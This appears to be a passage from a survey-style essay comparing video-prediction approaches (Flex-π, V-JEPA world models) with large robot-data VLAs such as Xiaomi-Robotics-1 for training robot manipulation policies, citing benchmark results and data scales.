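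On five simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, adding the object features raised success by 6.8%, and adding the 3D maps raised it by a further 20%. Flex-π still starts from the video model Wan2.2-5B, so the result supports adding to video prediction rather than replacing it. That model's compression software could also store the 3D maps almost perfectly, though it had trained only on ordinary pictures.

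Flex-π also supports Kapoor's finding about predicted futures. Given only an ordinary camera picture, the same trained model succeeded 40.2% of the time when it generated only movements and 60.4% when it also generated video. This test used few demonstrations, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 27,500 when they found that generating video made no difference on RoboTwin. Predicting the future may help most when a robot has few similar examples to learn from.

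The most fundamental objection is that a model shouldn't predict pixels. *RoboJEPA* (2026) traces this idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Pixels include details such as the grain of a table and the flicker of a lamp, and predicting these uses capacity without helping with a task such as moving a cup. V-JEPA, the video model that grew out of the proposal, predicts features instead. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes how one encoder processes a video with parts hidden, while a copy whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's processes the whole video. The model predicts the copy's features for the hidden parts without producing a picture.

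Self-Flow's feature loss is similar, but Self-Flow also keeps the task of generating the picture, which BFL needs because it sells pictures.

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then used a small amount of robot data to train an added predictor that takes robot actions as input. The result is a world model in the strict sense. It could move objects with a Franka arm by searching for actions that would lead to a goal picture. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), this takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a similar search that generates pixels. Both are far slower than a policy such as FLUX 3 Action, which outputs movements without a search.

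The survey also cites a study of models' internal features, which found that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes features useful for action. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a video generator also predicts when it continues a clip. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites another analysis, which suggests that models like V-JEPA cope better with damaged or hidden parts of a picture. This helps when a robot's arm blocks its camera. However, these models don't produce video that engineers can inspect or companies can sell.

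Researchers have begun to build world action models on V-JEPA features. *La-JEPA* (2026) trains a compact one from scratch and raises the question of whether robot policies need a video generator's architecture. V-JEPA learned its features from video, so even complete success with this approach would weaken the case for generating pixels but not for learning from video.

### Robot data as an alternative to video

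Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have to learn how objects move from robot recordings alone, which Pai and colleagues say requires an unsustainable amount of data. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a VLA that doesn't predict video, shows what a company can achieve by collecting data on a large scale. It trained on more than 100,000 hours of people handling objects with portable grippers that record each movement, then on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from robots.

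Software labelled each short segment with a description of how the gripper and objects changed, so the model learned to link movements to results described in words instead of pixels. The model then scored 57.6% on RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, beating the previous record of 46.6%. On four difficult real tasks, with less than ten hours of data per task on average, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5.

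Video prediction is therefore not essential for a strong robot policy. But Xiaomi had more than 300 times as much data as mimic and BMW collected for their study, and few robotics companies could match that. Portable grippers make collection cheaper, since nobody has to operate a robot, but people still have to perform every task.

Yan and colleagues give a rough idea of how far video can replace robot data. Flex-π was pretrained on about 500 hours of robot data, while a VLA called Qwen-RobotManip had 76 times as much. On RoboTwin, the best version of Flex-π reached 94.6% and the best version of Qwen-RobotManip reached 93.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera position and other conditions, the VLA led by 91.4% to 88.6%, but a version trained without its large robot dataset reached only 78.3%. Video pretraining and robot data seem to be partial substitutes, and which is better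 value depends on what a company already has.

Neither comparison shows whether video would still help a model with 100,000 hours of robot data. Xiaomi could test this by adding a video loss to the same model and training it on the same recordings. In the BMW study, FLUX-mimic's lead over π0.5 shrank as the number of demonstrations increased, which suggests the benefit would be smaller. However, that experiment stopped at 32 hours.

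The effect of general video pretraining is also hard to isolate. Every version of Fast-WAM and iWAM started from the same pretrained video model, so those experiments only compare ways of using it. The closest test is still the one by Pai and colleagues, who gave a video backbone and an image-and-text backbone the same robot data and found a large advantage for video. Even so, it isn't clear from that result what the video backbone had learned. It could be physics or better knowledge of how hands and objects usually move.

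None of these studies tests whether a backbone with better physics makes a better robot. Liu and colleagues' method makes such a test possible because it produces two versions of one generator with similar video quality but different physics scores. Researchers could train both on the same robot demonstrations and compare them on tasks such as pushing, pouring and catching, where physics errors should cause failures.
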